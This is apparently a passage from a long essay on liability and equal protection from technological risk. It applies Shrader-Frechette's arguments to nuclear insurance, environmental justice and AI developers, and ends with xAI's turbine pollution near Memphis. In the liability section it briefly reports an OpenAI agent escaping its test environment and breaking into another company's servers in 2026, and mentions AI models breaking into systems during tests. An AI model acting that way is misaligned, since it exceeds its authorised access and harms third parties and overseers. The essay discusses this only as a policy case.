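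The American Nuclear Society puts the present American limit on liability at about $16.1 billion per nuclear accident. Each site carries $500 million in private insurance, and after a larger accident the owners of all the big reactors contribute to a common pool. Prices are about two and a half times their 1990 level, so the old cap would be worth roughly $18 billion today, a little more than the present one.

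The money would also arrive slowly. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) says that owners owe at most $24.7 million a year for each reactor, or about $2.3 billion for all 95. At that rate the pool would take nearly seven years to pay out in full. Congress would have to approve any compensation above the liability limit, and the Act doesn't specify where the funds would come from. No accident has yet led to claims that exceeded the first layer of private insurance. The largest set of claims followed Three Mile Island and led to payments of about $71 million, according to an earlier version of the brief.

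The Department of Energy (2023) defends the Act's indemnity for its own contractors, under which the government promises to cover their liability. It argues that the indemnity improves safety, costs the government little and protects injured people. The last claim has some force. Because all the owners contribute, victims don't depend on the solvency of one utility. After the most serious accidents, operators must also give up most of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove that anyone was careless. If Congress abolished the scheme, victims might collect less than $16 billion.

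Removing a liability cap isn't enough to ensure that victims are paid. Japan's law placed no limit on TEPCO's liability, but the company could not have paid, and the state had to advance the money. Shrader-Frechette's objection is therefore a strong argument against capping payments but a weak one against a shared fund. A better law would keep the fund and make the company at fault liable for everything beyond it.

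### Liability without fault and without limit

In most injury cases, an American court orders payment only if the victim proves that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm. Shrader-Frechette thinks this is too much to ask of people harmed by a hazardous technology. They may not know that anyone exposed them to a chemical, the company usually has the records, and a lawsuit can cost more than it recovers. She reports that in Colorado fewer than two people a year typically received workers' compensation for occupational cancer, though epidemiologists estimated that many times that number deserved it. A company also has little reason to prevent losses that are too small for anyone to sue over.

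She proposes that whoever imposes a risk should pay in full for the resulting harm, without the victim having to prove fault. Liability without fault is usually called strict liability, and she asks for it by that name in *Burying Uncertainty*, but at one point she confusingly promises to argue for "full, but not strict, liability". New Jersey already had a strict liability rule for major hazardous-waste facilities. She also proposes a fund, financed largely by hazardous industries, to pay victims who cannot identify or collect from whoever harmed them.

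Her second remedy is to make causation easier to prove. American law already presumed that certain coal miners with black lung disease had contracted it at work, and she favours similar presumptions for other exposures. Her best example is diethylstilbestrol, or DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage. Some women whose mothers had taken it developed cancer years later. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the plaintiff could not show which of the 200 to 300 companies that had sold DES made her mother's pills, but six or seven of them had about 90 percent of the market. The California Supreme Court held each defendant liable for its share of the market unless it could show that it had not made the pills.

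Shrader-Frechette overstates the ruling when she says it shows that plaintiffs need not prove that the defendants caused the harm. Sindell still had to prove that DES had caused her illness, and the court excused her only from showing whose DES it was. The lawyer Peter Huber opposed going even this far. In one of the papers that *Equity and Compensation* summarises, he objected to dividing liability according to uncertain evidence about causes and wanted administrative agencies, not courts, to decide on compensation. Daniel Hoffman wanted to leave the decisions with the courts and require them to divide the damages among the responsible parties.

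The DES rule would work badly for AI. A pensioner whom a criminal has tricked with a cloned voice can't say which company's model produced it, so her position resembles Sindell's. But the drug companies all sold essentially the same drug, so a company's share of sales was a reasonable estimate of its share of the harm. AI models have different safeguards, and dividing the bill by market share would charge careful developers for harm done with careless developers' models. It would make more sense to presume that a suspected model was involved unless its developer's records showed otherwise. However, this would give developers a reason to store people's conversations, which has its own dangers, and it would not work for models that criminals run on their own computers.

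### The objection about innovation

Shrader-Frechette answers the objection that full liability would shut down new technologies. She argues that economic efficiency doesn't justify limiting people's rights, and that companies wouldn't have to bear the cost alone. The government could insure technologies that are essential to the public good, and investors could form insurance pools for others. If no private insurer will accept a risk, she adds, perhaps taxpayers shouldn't either. Even then, companies could develop the technology with people who had given informed consent and signed releases, as in medical experiments.

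The last suggestion works for a drug trial but not for a reactor, whose neighbours have signed nothing. Her claim that full liability need not stop innovation is also hard to reconcile with her own evidence. If the Atomic Industrial Forum was right, full liability would have kept private companies out of nuclear power. It would be more consistent to say that full liability would sometimes stop a technology, and that this is right when the technology survives only because its victims bear the losses.

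Economists have a better version of the objection. A company that pays for all the harm it causes but receives only part of the benefit will do too little of a useful thing. A vaccine, for example, protects people who never buy it. This is a good argument for subsidising a valuable technology from taxes, but not for a liability cap, which takes the subsidy from whoever happens to be injured.

### What AI developers could pay

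Whether AI developers could meet Shrader-Frechette's demands depends on the size of the loss. They could easily afford to compensate people for the smallest losses. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 after the airline's chatbot gave wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline paid, not the company that built the underlying software. The case was worth bringing because a small-claims tribunal could hear it, but most people who lose $100 to a wrong answer will not sue.

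Group lawsuits can solve this problem, and Shrader-Frechette recommends using them more. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A leading developer can therefore pay a very large bill. But American copyright law lets a court award a set amount for each work, so the authors did not have to prove what they had lost, whereas victims of fraud would have to.

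Even a loss to one customer can be impossible to compensate. After her 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters, but no payment to her could compensate him.

Compensating the victims of a large cyberattack would be much harder. The White House estimated that NotPetya, malicious software that spread from Ukraine in 2017, caused more than $10 billion in damage worldwide. The attack did not involve AI. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). If a court held the company responsible for an attack as damaging as NotPetya, the damages would equal about a quarter's revenue and roughly double that quarter's loss.

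OpenAI could pay only with money from investors, and a company whose model had just caused a global attack would find it hard to raise any. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made more than $100 billion in profit in 2025 and could pay such a bill from earnings. No American law caps AI developers' liability as Price-Anderson caps that of reactor owners. Instead, bankruptcy limits how much victims can collect, and that limit is lower for some developers than for others. AI developers also do not have to contribute to a common pool, so the victims of an insolvent developer could not collect from the rest of the industry.

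Private insurance would cover little of the difference. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the amount was much lower. $300 million is 3 percent of a $10 billion loss, about the same proportion that Shrader-Frechette objected to in the nuclear case.

Insurers have also been withdrawing. The paper reported the following month that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to sell policies that exclude AI-related claims. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A few specialist insurers do sell AI cover. The chance that one faulty model will produce thousands of claims on the same day is a bigger problem for the industry than the size of any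 single claim, because insurance depends on most customers not suffering a loss at once.

These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, but they matter to victims too. If a hospital's insurer will not pay for an error by the hospital's AI system, a patient must collect from the hospital or the developer. By Shrader-Frechette's reasoning, insurers' reluctance is also evidence about the technology, though weak evidence. An insurer may refuse a new risk because it has no past claims to base a price on, not because the risk is large.

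A large enough disaster could leave nobody to pay or receive compensation afterward, but one can still calculate what paying beforehand would cost. American agencies value each death avoided at $10 million, so a one-in-a-million chance of death is worth about $10. A developer that imposed this chance on all eight billion people would owe them $80 billion, twice OpenAI's annualized third-quarter revenue. If the chance were 1 percent, it would owe each person $100,000, or $800 trillion in total, about seven times the world's annual output.

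The calculation is crude because people in poorer countries would accept less money, nobody knows the true probability of extinction, and the value of lives that would never begin is left out. Still, it shows that a developer could afford to buy people's acceptance only if the risk of extinction were tiny. Even if free chatbots count as compensation for the risk, people who don't use them don't receive it.

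### Bills to widen or narrow developers' liability

Lawmakers and campaigners have proposed several of Shrader-Frechette's remedies for AI, apparently without drawing on her work. American courts already apply strict liability to activities they consider abnormally dangerous. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil compares frontier AI with blasting and keeping a pet tiger. A person injured by either can collect damages even if whoever was responsible took reasonable precautions. To count as abnormally dangerous, an activity must also be uncommon. More than a billion people use AI, but only a few companies develop frontier models, so the comparison works better for developing AI than for using it.

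The Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a model bill that would treat frontier AI as abnormally dangerous. The institute argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence about design and training is inside developers' laboratories. It also objects that developers use contracts to shift responsibility onto smaller companies that build on their models.

A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) addresses those contracts by allowing joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect the full amount from any one of the companies responsible, leaving the companies to argue among themselves about who pays. Shrader-Frechette discusses a Texas precedent, *Landers v. East Texas Salt Water Disposal Company*, in which salt water from two companies' pipelines had ruined the same lake and the court let the owner seek damages for all the harm from either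 company.

Proposals in Congress vary in what a victim would have to prove. The AI LEAD Act, proposed in 2025 by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin, would treat AI systems as products. Both private parties and attorneys general could sue, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. But one clause, quoted in Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine critical of the bill, makes developers liable for failing to take "reasonable care", so a victim suing under that clause would still have to prove fault. A discussion draft called the Trump America AI Act would give both developers and companies that deploy AI a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

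The SAFE AI Act, another discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). This would suit the owners of the systems that AI models broke into during tests in 2026, since they had no contract with the developers. It may not help people attacked by a criminal using a model, because the model would be doing what its user intended. Whether the draft covers such cases will depend on how Congress defines an unintended action.

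Republican senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would instead protect developers. When professionals such as doctors and lawyers use AI in their work, developers that published specified information about their models would have a safe harbour from lawsuits, and the professional would remain responsible to the client. VentureBeat describes the exchange as "transparency as the price of limited liability".

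Shrader-Frechette made a similar proposal, suggesting that a statute could reduce the total liability of companies that warn potential victims in time. This is hard to reconcile with her call, in the same chapter, to end liability limits, since reducing total liability is a kind of limit. Her version at least requires companies to warn the people at risk, although a warning is of little use to someone who can't avoid the danger. Under the RISE Act, the information would be useful mainly to the doctor, while the patient would lose the right to sue the developer.

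OpenAI's blueprint for federal legislation includes liability for severe harms with "no blanket safe harbor", but only as a principle. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises the blueprint for relying on methods that don't yet exist for evaluating severe risks. If a law excused developers from liability when they passed such evaluations, victims would lose their claims because of tests that nobody has yet designed.

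### Charging for a disaster before it happens

None of these bills solves the problem of a loss too large for any company to pay. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his work, Weil criticizes current American law for requiring provable negligence and for restricting punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss that courts normally use to punish outrageous conduct. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he points out that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes after which compensation would not be feasible. Because a developer can lose no more than it owns, it has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs ten times its assets or a thousand times.

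Weil therefore wants courts to charge developers for the uninsurable risk in advance, by adding punitive damages when the same kind of danger causes a smaller accident. Suppose a developer's methods can be expected to cause one disaster for every 1,000 small accidents. Each accident causes a loss of $10 million, which the developer can pay, and the disaster causes a loss of $100 billion, which it can't. For each accident, a court would award the victim $10 million in compensation and add $100 million in punitive damages, a thousandth of the loss from the disaster. Over 1,000 accidents the developer would pay $110 billion, which equals all the harm its methods are expected to cause. Under ordinary rules it would pay $10 billion and have much less reason to change its methods.

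The right award depends on how many small accidents happen for each disaster, which nobody can check. If there were one disaster for every 100 small accidents, the right award would be $1.01 billion, and if there were one for every 10,000, it would be $20 million. Juries would have to choose among such figures without ever having seen the disaster. Awards of this size may also be unconstitutional. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely satisfy the right to due process. The ratio in the example is already ten to one, and it would be a thousand to one if the disaster cost $10 trillion. Weil describes his proposals as much more controversial than his account of existing law.

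Weil limits the extra damages to accidents that reveal something about the larger danger. A chatbot that misquotes a fare reveals almost nothing, but more is revealed when an OpenAI agent escapes its test environment and breaks into another company's servers, as one did in July 2026, according to Tech Policy Press (2026). The direct loss from such an intrusion may be small, so ordinary damages would hardly affect the developer. His formula bases the award on how much the measures that would have prevented the accident would also reduce the risk of disaster.

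Without that condition, developers might work on preventing the accidents that lead to lawsuits and neglect the greater danger. The approach also depends on accidents happening. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that liability works poorly for disasters that are unlikely to give any warning. An engineered pandemic might be an example, if the first successful attempt were also the worst. Weil also does not think liability could hold a leading laboratory responsible for harm that follows when its progress pushes competitors to hurry.

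Developers would also need to be able to pay the larger awards. An award of $110 million is about one day of OpenAI's present revenue, but 1,000 such awards would take more than two and a half years of it. A Harvard College (2026) announcement of a talk by Weil describes a framework that also requires liability insurance, in amounts that rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. If no insurer would sell the policy, the developer could not deploy the model. Shrader-Frechette suggested much the same test when she wrote that taxpayers perhaps should not bear risks that private insurers refuse.

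Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate frontier AI properly. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the main problem, that developers create risks for other people without bearing the cost. Liability also doesn't require regulators to know in advance which precautions work. But a regulator can stop a dangerous release, while a court usually acts only after somebody has been harmed.

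By Shrader-Frechette's standards, the more serious difficulty is who would receive the money. In the example, the victim of a small accident would collect $110 million for a $10 million loss, and the people a disaster might kill would collect nothing. Several American states already take a share of punitive damages, and a legislature could spend such a share on protecting the public from the larger risk. The payment would still be a penalty that encourages caution, and it would not compensate everyone exposed. Under her rule about incompensable risks, a developer that paid it would still need their consent.

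## Why should equal protection from risk be the default?

A company could compensate everyone it harms and still put nearly all of the danger on one neighbourhood. Shrader-Frechette's requirement of equal protection concerns this choice about who bears the danger. Her main argument for it in *Risk and Rationality* comes in a chapter on uncertainty, where she uses it to support maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. One can accept the argument for equality without accepting that rule. It runs roughly as follows:

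1. Everyone deserves equal consideration of their interests.
2. Everyone therefore has an equal prima facie right to life and bodily security.
3. Putting one group at greater risk than others, without compensation and for no good reason, violates that right.
4. So equal treatment needs no defence, and anyone who wants to treat people unequally must justify it in each case.
5. Efficiency can justify unequal treatment only if everyone benefits, including the people who come off worse, which means that it must promote equality in the long run.
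6. Technological growth that leaves risks unequally shared has not promoted equality.
7. So efficiency does not justify exposing some people to more technological risk than others.

The fourth of these claims is the principle of prima facie political equality, which depends on equal consideration. Shrader-Frechette gives four reasons for equal consideration. First, all humans have the same capacity for a happy life. Second, free, informed and rational people would probably agree to principles of equal protection. Third, those principles underlie other moral ideas, such as fairness, rights and autonomy. Fourth, the idea of law presupposes that people in similar situations receive equal treatment.

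The claim about happiness is the most doubtful, since severe depression may reduce a person's capacity for it. In a later paper on human rights (2007), Shrader-Frechette instead follows philosophers such as Ronald Dworkin, who hold that people have equal rights because they are human, not because of some factual characteristic that an infant or a comatose patient may lack. The appeal to rational agreement does not settle much by itself, because the economist John Harsanyi argued that rational people who did not know their own place in society would choose whatever gave the highest average welfare. The appeal to law is true but limited, since a city can apply its zoning rules to everybody in the same way and still put all its factories in one district.

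The connection with rights is the best of the four reasons. Most people who believe in a right to life think everyone has it equally, and it is hard to see why that right should protect a woman less because her neighbours are poor.

### Equal treatment is not the same treatment

Aristotle said that justice means treating equals equally and unequals unequally. Under his formula, equal treatment needs as much justification as unequal treatment, because both depend on showing whether the people are alike. Shrader-Frechette demands a defence only of unequal treatment, so she needs a reason beyond Aristotle's formula.

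Her account of equality makes this harder, because she follows Dworkin in thinking that people have a right to the same concern and respect when officials make decisions, not to identical shares or identical treatment. A school that gave every child identical lessons would fail both the gifted and the disabled. Some pesticides can kill young animals at 1 percent of the lethal adult dose, so a single limit for everyone may protect children much less than adults. Merit, need, past injury and the value of incentives can all justify treating people differently, and so can responsibility. She says that if a man builds a pesticide plant in Houston and its fumes make his neighbour ill, it would be wrong to give both men's interests in the emissions the same weight.

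But if equal treatment means giving people whatever their claims justify, the principle threatens to become empty, because the owner of a plant will say that the plant already does this. The principle has force only if some observable fact is enough to require a defence, and the obvious candidate is a difference in risk. If one neighbourhood is ten times as likely as another to suffer a toxic leak, somebody has to explain why. A good explanation might be that the residents agreed to the plant and receive something in return, so a difference in risk is evidence of unequal treatment but not proof of it. It is also practical to ask the company for the explanation, because the company knows why it chose the site and the residents usually don't.

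In *Environmental Justice*, Shrader-Frechette divides the principle into distributive justice, the proper sharing of benefits and burdens, and participative justice, an equal chance of consideration in decisions, including the right to consent. In *Reconceiving Environmental Justice*, the political theorist David Schlosberg gives a reason to include both. He argues that defining environmental justice as fair distribution is incomplete, because activists and communities ask for much more.

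The two halves, distribution and participation, can conflict. One of Shrader-Frechette's cases concerns the Mescalero Apache, who faced a proposal to store nuclear waste on their land. McShane reports that severe poverty, and threats against tribe members who opposed the proposal, made the choice coercive, so the proposal failed on participation as well as distribution. If a prosperous tribe had freely accepted the waste, the risk would still have been distributed unequally, but an outsider who blocked the storage site in the name of equality would have overruled the tribe. Shrader-Frechette's view would let the tribe's decision stand if the payment was adequate, because she holds that adequate compensation can excuse an inequality.

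### What an average hides

Suppose a plant exposes the 10,000 people of a town to an average yearly risk of death of one in a million. Everyone might face that same risk, or a hundred people living beside the plant might each face a risk of one in 10,000 while the rest face none. The average risk and the expected number of deaths are the same in both cases, but in the second a hundred people bear all the danger.

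Shrader-Frechette gives the example of a municipal waste incinerator whose emissions included dioxin, arsenic and chromium. Assessors' estimates of the maximum lifetime cancer risk to an individual from the emissions varied a thousandfold. Combining this range with the two-hundredfold difference in people's sensitivity to chemicals, she concludes that one person could easily bear 100,000 times another's risk, even though they shared the same average. This figure is extreme because it compares a highly exposed and very sensitive person with someone who is neither, and part of the thousandfold range seems to reflect uncertainty about the estimates rather than differences between people. Her point would hold equally well if the difference were a hundredfold.

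Assessors can also hide an inequality by the way they draw a map. In *Environmental Justice and Procedural Safeguards*, Walsh and Shrader-Frechette examine the Department of Energy's 1999 plan to expand work at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. A 1994 executive order on environmental justice required federal agencies to identify disproportionate harm to minorities and the poor. The department divided the land around the laboratory into sixteen wedges, then divided the wedges into sectors with circles ten miles apart. Only two of the sixteen sectors nearest the laboratory had a population more than 25 percent minority or poor, and the department concluded that the plan would put no disproportionate risk on either group.

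But within those ten-mile sectors, poor and minority residents lived closest to the laboratory's nuclear and waste facilities, while wealthier residents lived farther out. The boundaries also split the Pueblo of San Ildefonso, a Native American community next to the laboratory, among six sectors, none of which counted as low-income.

The department estimated that the most exposed person in the nearby Pajarito area, where many residents were poor or Native American, would receive 4.39 millirem of radiation a year. This was the third-highest dose for any population within fifty miles, but only about 1 percent of what an average American receives from natural sources. By the department's ratio of dose to cancer deaths, that dose implies a yearly risk of fatal cancer of about two in a million, slightly above the level at which American regulators usually act. Walsh and Shrader-Frechette therefore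 have a strong case that the department's method could not have detected a serious inequality, but their case that it concealed a grave danger is weaker.

They also argue that even if everyone within fifty miles faced the same danger, minorities bore a disproportionate risk because they made up 54 percent of those people. This is a mistake as it stands, because each group would then bear exactly its share of the local risk. It would make more sense to compare the people near the laboratory with the whole country, which is supposed to benefit from its weapons.

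### The efficiency objection

The main objection to equal protection is that it costs too much. A regulator who spends $10 million to make fifty families beside a smelter as safe as everyone else cannot spend that money on road repairs that might save more lives. Some utilitarians would reason the same way about the past. At the worst point in the building of the American transcontinental railroad, about three in every thousand workers died each year, and a utilitarian might accept those deaths because of the prosperity that followed.

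Shrader-Frechette replies that this uses some people as a means to other people's ends, and that if a majority may do so whenever that raises the total, people in a minority have no real rights. She does not rule out efficiency altogether. She adopts the moral philosopher William Frankena's test, under which a society can justify an inequality by showing that it promotes equality in the long run. Elsewhere she states the test more loosely, saying that discrimination must benefit everyone, including those who suffer it.

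These two versions are not equivalent. A plant that raises its neighbours' incomes by 5 percent and its owners' by 20 percent meets the looser version because everybody benefits, but it fails Frankena's because it widens the gap between the two groups.

Her evidence addresses Frankena's version. She reports that the American standard of living had risen over the preceding 35 years, but the poorest fifth of the population still received 5 percent of the wealth and the richest fifth 41 percent. The figures match official statistics for family income, not wealth, which was far more concentrated. She also says that technology generally destroys jobs, and that most new American jobs were in services. But total American employment, including service jobs, rose by about 80 percent between 1960 and 1990.

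Later income figures support her. According to the Census Bureau, the poorest fifth of households received just under 4 percent of income before tax in 1990 and about 3 percent in 2022, while the richest fifth's share rose from about 47 to about 52 percent. But poor households gained in absolute terms. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the poorest fifth's average income, after taxes and government benefits, grew by about 85 percent between 1979 and 2016, while that of the richest 1 percent more than tripled. Growth in this period did not meet Frankena's test, though it may have met the looser one.

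Health is a better measure than income of whether people are equally protected from harm, and the evidence on it is mixed. Raj Chetty and colleagues found in 2016 that life expectancy had risen by more than two years since 2001 among the richest 5 percent of Americans, and hardly at all among the poorest 5 percent. But the gap between Black and white Americans shrank from about seven years in 1990 to about three and a half in 2014, before the pandemic widened it again. In 2020, Jonathan Colmer and colleagues reported that fine-particle air pollution had fallen by about 70 percent between 1981 and 2016. The difference between the dirtiest and cleanest neighbourhoods had narrowed, but the neighbourhoods that were dirtiest at the start were still mostly the dirtiest at the end. Much of this improvement came from regulation that industry had resisted as costly and inefficient.

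Worldwide, the case for growth is stronger. Extreme poverty has fallen by more than half since 1990, largely because of growth in Asia, and the death rate of children under five has fallen by a similar proportion. A critic can fairly say that Shrader-Frechette looked at only one rich country.

However, these figures can't settle whether a particular plant is fair, because her principle requires a justification each time someone imposes an unequal risk. Neither economic growth nor a constant distribution of income shows whether the families beside the smelter gained or lost. That depends on what they would have had without it. A company would meet the looser version of the test if it could show that the smelter left those families better off, even after counting the danger to their health.

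### Equalising by harming everyone

McShane complains that *Environmental Justice* never clearly states its principle, and some of the book's other wording is also unclear. For example, Shrader-Frechette asks for the deliberations of experts and of people with a stake in the outcome to have "equal weight", but does not explain what this means. An engineer and a resident should plausibly have an equal say over whether a valve's failure rate is acceptable, but it would be odd to average the engineer's estimate of that rate with the resident's guess.

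Another example is Shrader-Frechette's description of the environmental justice movement as an attempt to equalise the burdens of pollution. A government could achieve that by polluting clean neighbourhoods until everybody suffered as much as the worst-off do now, which no activist wants. McShane considers these faults minor, since other passages make her intention clear.

In her 2007 paper, Shrader-Frechette says that the solution is to "minimize and equalize" the burdens of hazardous facilities, but the two aims can conflict. Suppose one policy leaves a poor district with a risk of eight in a million and a rich district with one in a million, while another leaves both with nine in a million. The second policy equalises the burdens but is worse for everyone, a problem known as levelling down. The looser version of Frankena's test gives the sensible answer, because even the poor district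 is better off with the unequal policy. Frankena's own version does so only if the unequal policy also brings the districts closer together in the long run.

In *Equality and Respect*, Harry Frankfurt argues that it matters whether people have bad lives, not whether others have better ones. His view would suggest protecting everybody from pollution up to an adequate standard and ignoring differences above it. Shrader-Frechette partly agrees, since she wants uniform minimum standards that nobody may bargain away. But Frankfurt's view seems incomplete. If officials send every new incinerator to the same district because its residents cannot afford lawyers, they treat those residents as mattering less, which is wrong even if each incinerator meets the standard. Frankfurt would probably call this a failure of respect, which may be a better name for it, but Shrader-Frechette's demand for equal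 consideration covers it too.

### Hazards sent abroad

As American regulators tightened workplace rules on asbestos, the Pennsylvania firm Amatex closed its asbestos plants in the United States and opened others just across the Mexican border. By Shrader-Frechette's account in *Risk and Rationality*, nobody monitored the dust there or told the workers about the danger, and they wore no respirators. Children walked to school along a dirt road littered with asbestos waste. Similarly, the US General Accounting Office found that 29 percent of exported American pesticides were either banned or not registered for use in the United States.

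Shrader-Frechette uses the term "isolationist strategy" for the view that a company exporting a hazard need only obey the law of the country that receives it. Her grounds for equality count against this view because they apply to people as human beings, not as fellow citizens. She accepts that a nation's own citizens have the first claim on its loyalty, but denies that they have the only claim.

Defenders of the trade reply that a dangerous job is better than none, and that poor countries need cheap pesticides to feed themselves. An executive of the Velsicol Chemical Company said of a pesticide banned in the United States, "We see nothing wrong with helping the hungry world eat." Shrader-Frechette answers that farmers in poor countries used between 50 and 70 percent of their pesticides on crops for export, so the labourers who breathed the chemicals seldom ate the crops, and the foreign earnings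 mostly benefited people in the cities. This answers the executive well, but it is weaker against the claim about jobs, since a labourer who grows cotton for export still earns a wage.

She also cites an estimate that pesticides killed about 49,000 people a year, many of them in poor countries. The figure covers pesticides in general, so it does not measure the harm from banned exports.

A product banned in one country may still be right for another. The United States banned most uses of DDT in 1972, when the country had almost no malaria. In 2006 the World Health Organization endorsed spraying DDT indoors in places where malaria still killed many children. Shrader-Frechette's distinction between equal treatment and the same treatment allows for such differences in need. The distinction doesn't justify Amatex's conduct, because people in Mexico need protection from asbestos as much as Americans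 do.

The argument Shrader-Frechette takes most seriously is that one company cannot stop the trade alone, because a firm that pays for safer plants will lose business to firms that don't. The philosopher Henry Shue held that companies must stop anyway, since nobody has a right to inflict harm to cut costs. Shrader-Frechette thinks this demands heroism, and she puts more of the responsibility on governments and on consumers in rich countries, who have the power to change the rules. This may let companies off too lightly. By her own standard they must do whatever doesn't require a heroic sacrifice, and Amatex could have told its workers what they were breathing.

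Governments have since adopted a modest version of the rules she wanted. Under the Rotterdam Convention, which took effect in 2004, exporters of listed chemicals must respect the importing country's decision on whether to accept them. This gives the importing government a choice, but it doesn't necessarily give the labourers one. Chrysotile, the most common kind of asbestos, is still not on the list because a few countries have repeatedly objected.

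### Whether the hazard or the poor came first

At home, too, hazardous facilities often stand among poor and minority residents, for more than one possible reason. In *What's Fairness Got to Do with It?* (1993), the law professor Vicki Been observes that officials tend to choose neighbourhoods that are unlikely to protest effectively. In 1984, consultants advised California's waste board to keep incinerators away from middle-class and wealthy neighbourhoods because residents there were better able to fight them. Alternatively, a facility may lower nearby house prices, so richer residents leave and poorer ones move in. Both processes would produce the same pattern of who lives near hazardous facilities.

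In 1994 Been investigated this possibility by returning to two earlier studies of waste sites in the American South. In one, the host communities were already disproportionately Black when the facilities arrived. In the other, which covered Houston, both the choice of sites and later moves by residents had contributed to the disparity. Been and Francis Gupta then studied several hundred hazardous-waste facilities across the country. In 1997 they reported little evidence that facilities opened since 1970 had gone disproportionately to Black neighbourhoods, though Hispanic neighbourhoods had received more than their share.

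Paul Mohai and Robin Saha, however, found in 2015 that minority and poor residents were already over-represented near the sites when the facilities arrived. One reason their result differed is that they counted everyone within a certain distance of a facility, whereas earlier researchers had often counted only residents of the same census tract, even if the facility stood on its edge. Distance is the better measure, so the evidence now favours the view that unequal siting explains much of the pattern, though some people may also have moved afterwards, and local histories differ.

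The answer affects who is to blame. A company that built on the edge of a mixed town did not choose to endanger the poor people who arrived later, and those people may have received cheaper housing in return for the danger. Shrader-Frechette could say that accepting cheap housing beside a waste site, like accepting high pay for dangerous work, need not be consent. She excuses inequalities that arise from natural causes, but a housing market shaped by poverty and discrimination is hardly a natural cause.

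The answer also affects which remedy would work. In 1990 New York City adopted "fair share" rules to spread undesirable facilities among its boroughs. Such rules can correct unfair siting, but the pattern will return if the poor move towards the hazards. Strict safety standards for every facility would protect the neighbours whoever they were. Been warns that every leading theory of fair siting meets serious philosophical and practical objections. One objection to spreading facilities evenly is that it may put an incinerator in a crowded district when a less populated one is available.

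American courts place the burden of proof on residents who challenge a site under the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The residents must prove that officials intended to discriminate, and Been reports that all such lawsuits had failed. Under Shrader-Frechette's principle of prima facie political equality, residents would need to show only that they bore more risk than others, and officials would then have to justify the difference.

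## Does frontier AI expose people to unequal risk?

The AI case closest to those Shrader-Frechette studied is in and around Memphis, Tennessee. Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, burns natural gas there to power the data centres behind its chatbot, Grok. The danger comes from exhaust fumes rather than from anything the model does, so her argument applies with little change.

### The turbines at Memphis and Southaven

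xAI set up its first data centre in 2024, in an industrial park in the south-west of the city. Nearby is Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood that freed slaves founded, as they had founded Forest Grove. Wittenberg (2025) reported in *'How come I can't breathe?'* that 35 gas turbines were running at the site without permits or the usual pollution controls, in an area that already led Tennessee in emergency visits for asthma. In July 2025 the county gave the company a permit for 15 turbines, and the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, appealed against it.

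The same month, the company acquired land across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power a second data centre, Colossus 2, about a mile away in Memphis. Connecting a large data centre to the grid can take years, and installing turbines on trailers is quicker. Four days after xAI described its plan, Mississippi's environmental regulator wrote that the turbines needed no permit, because each would stay on its trailer and leave within twelve months. The NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) counts 18 turbines there by the end of August, 27 by December and 33 by the following April. By July 2026 there were 69. Rozier's *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* (2026) reports that the company added them without telling the state beforehand. When asked in May whether there was any limit, the regulator said it was "evaluating the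 situation".

Gas turbines give off nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and form smog and fine particles. Selective catalytic reduction removes most of them, but only 14 of the 69 turbines had it. Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, estimate that the turbines without it produced 78 percent of the site's electricity and 98 percent of its nitrogen oxides from April to July. The whole fleet emitted nitrogen oxides at a rate of about 1,900 metric tons a year, roughly five times the limit for the permanent turbines that will replace it. The NAACP gives a higher figure, 2,508 tons for the first 33 turbines alone, because it counts what the turbines could emit rather than what they did emit.

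Qiang and colleagues also used satellite readings to look for the pollution. They compared nitrogen dioxide within 5 kilometres of the turbines with levels over similar land 10 to 20 kilometres away, and then with the same days and hours in the two previous years. Between April and July 2026 the level near the turbines rose by about half. No other change among 656 American urban locations since 2020 was as unusual. The rise grew with the turbine fleet and shifted with the wind, and two nearby power stations would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did to cause it.

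About 116,000 people live where the increase was greatest, two-thirds of them in Tennessee. Of these, 76 percent are Black and 27 percent live below the federal poverty line, compared with 52 and 18 percent in Shelby County, which contains Memphis, and 33 and 10 percent in DeSoto County, which contains Southaven. The nearest official nitrogen dioxide monitor with recent data is 25 kilometres away, so routine monitoring would not have detected the inequality, much as the Department of Energy's map failed to show it at Los Alamos.

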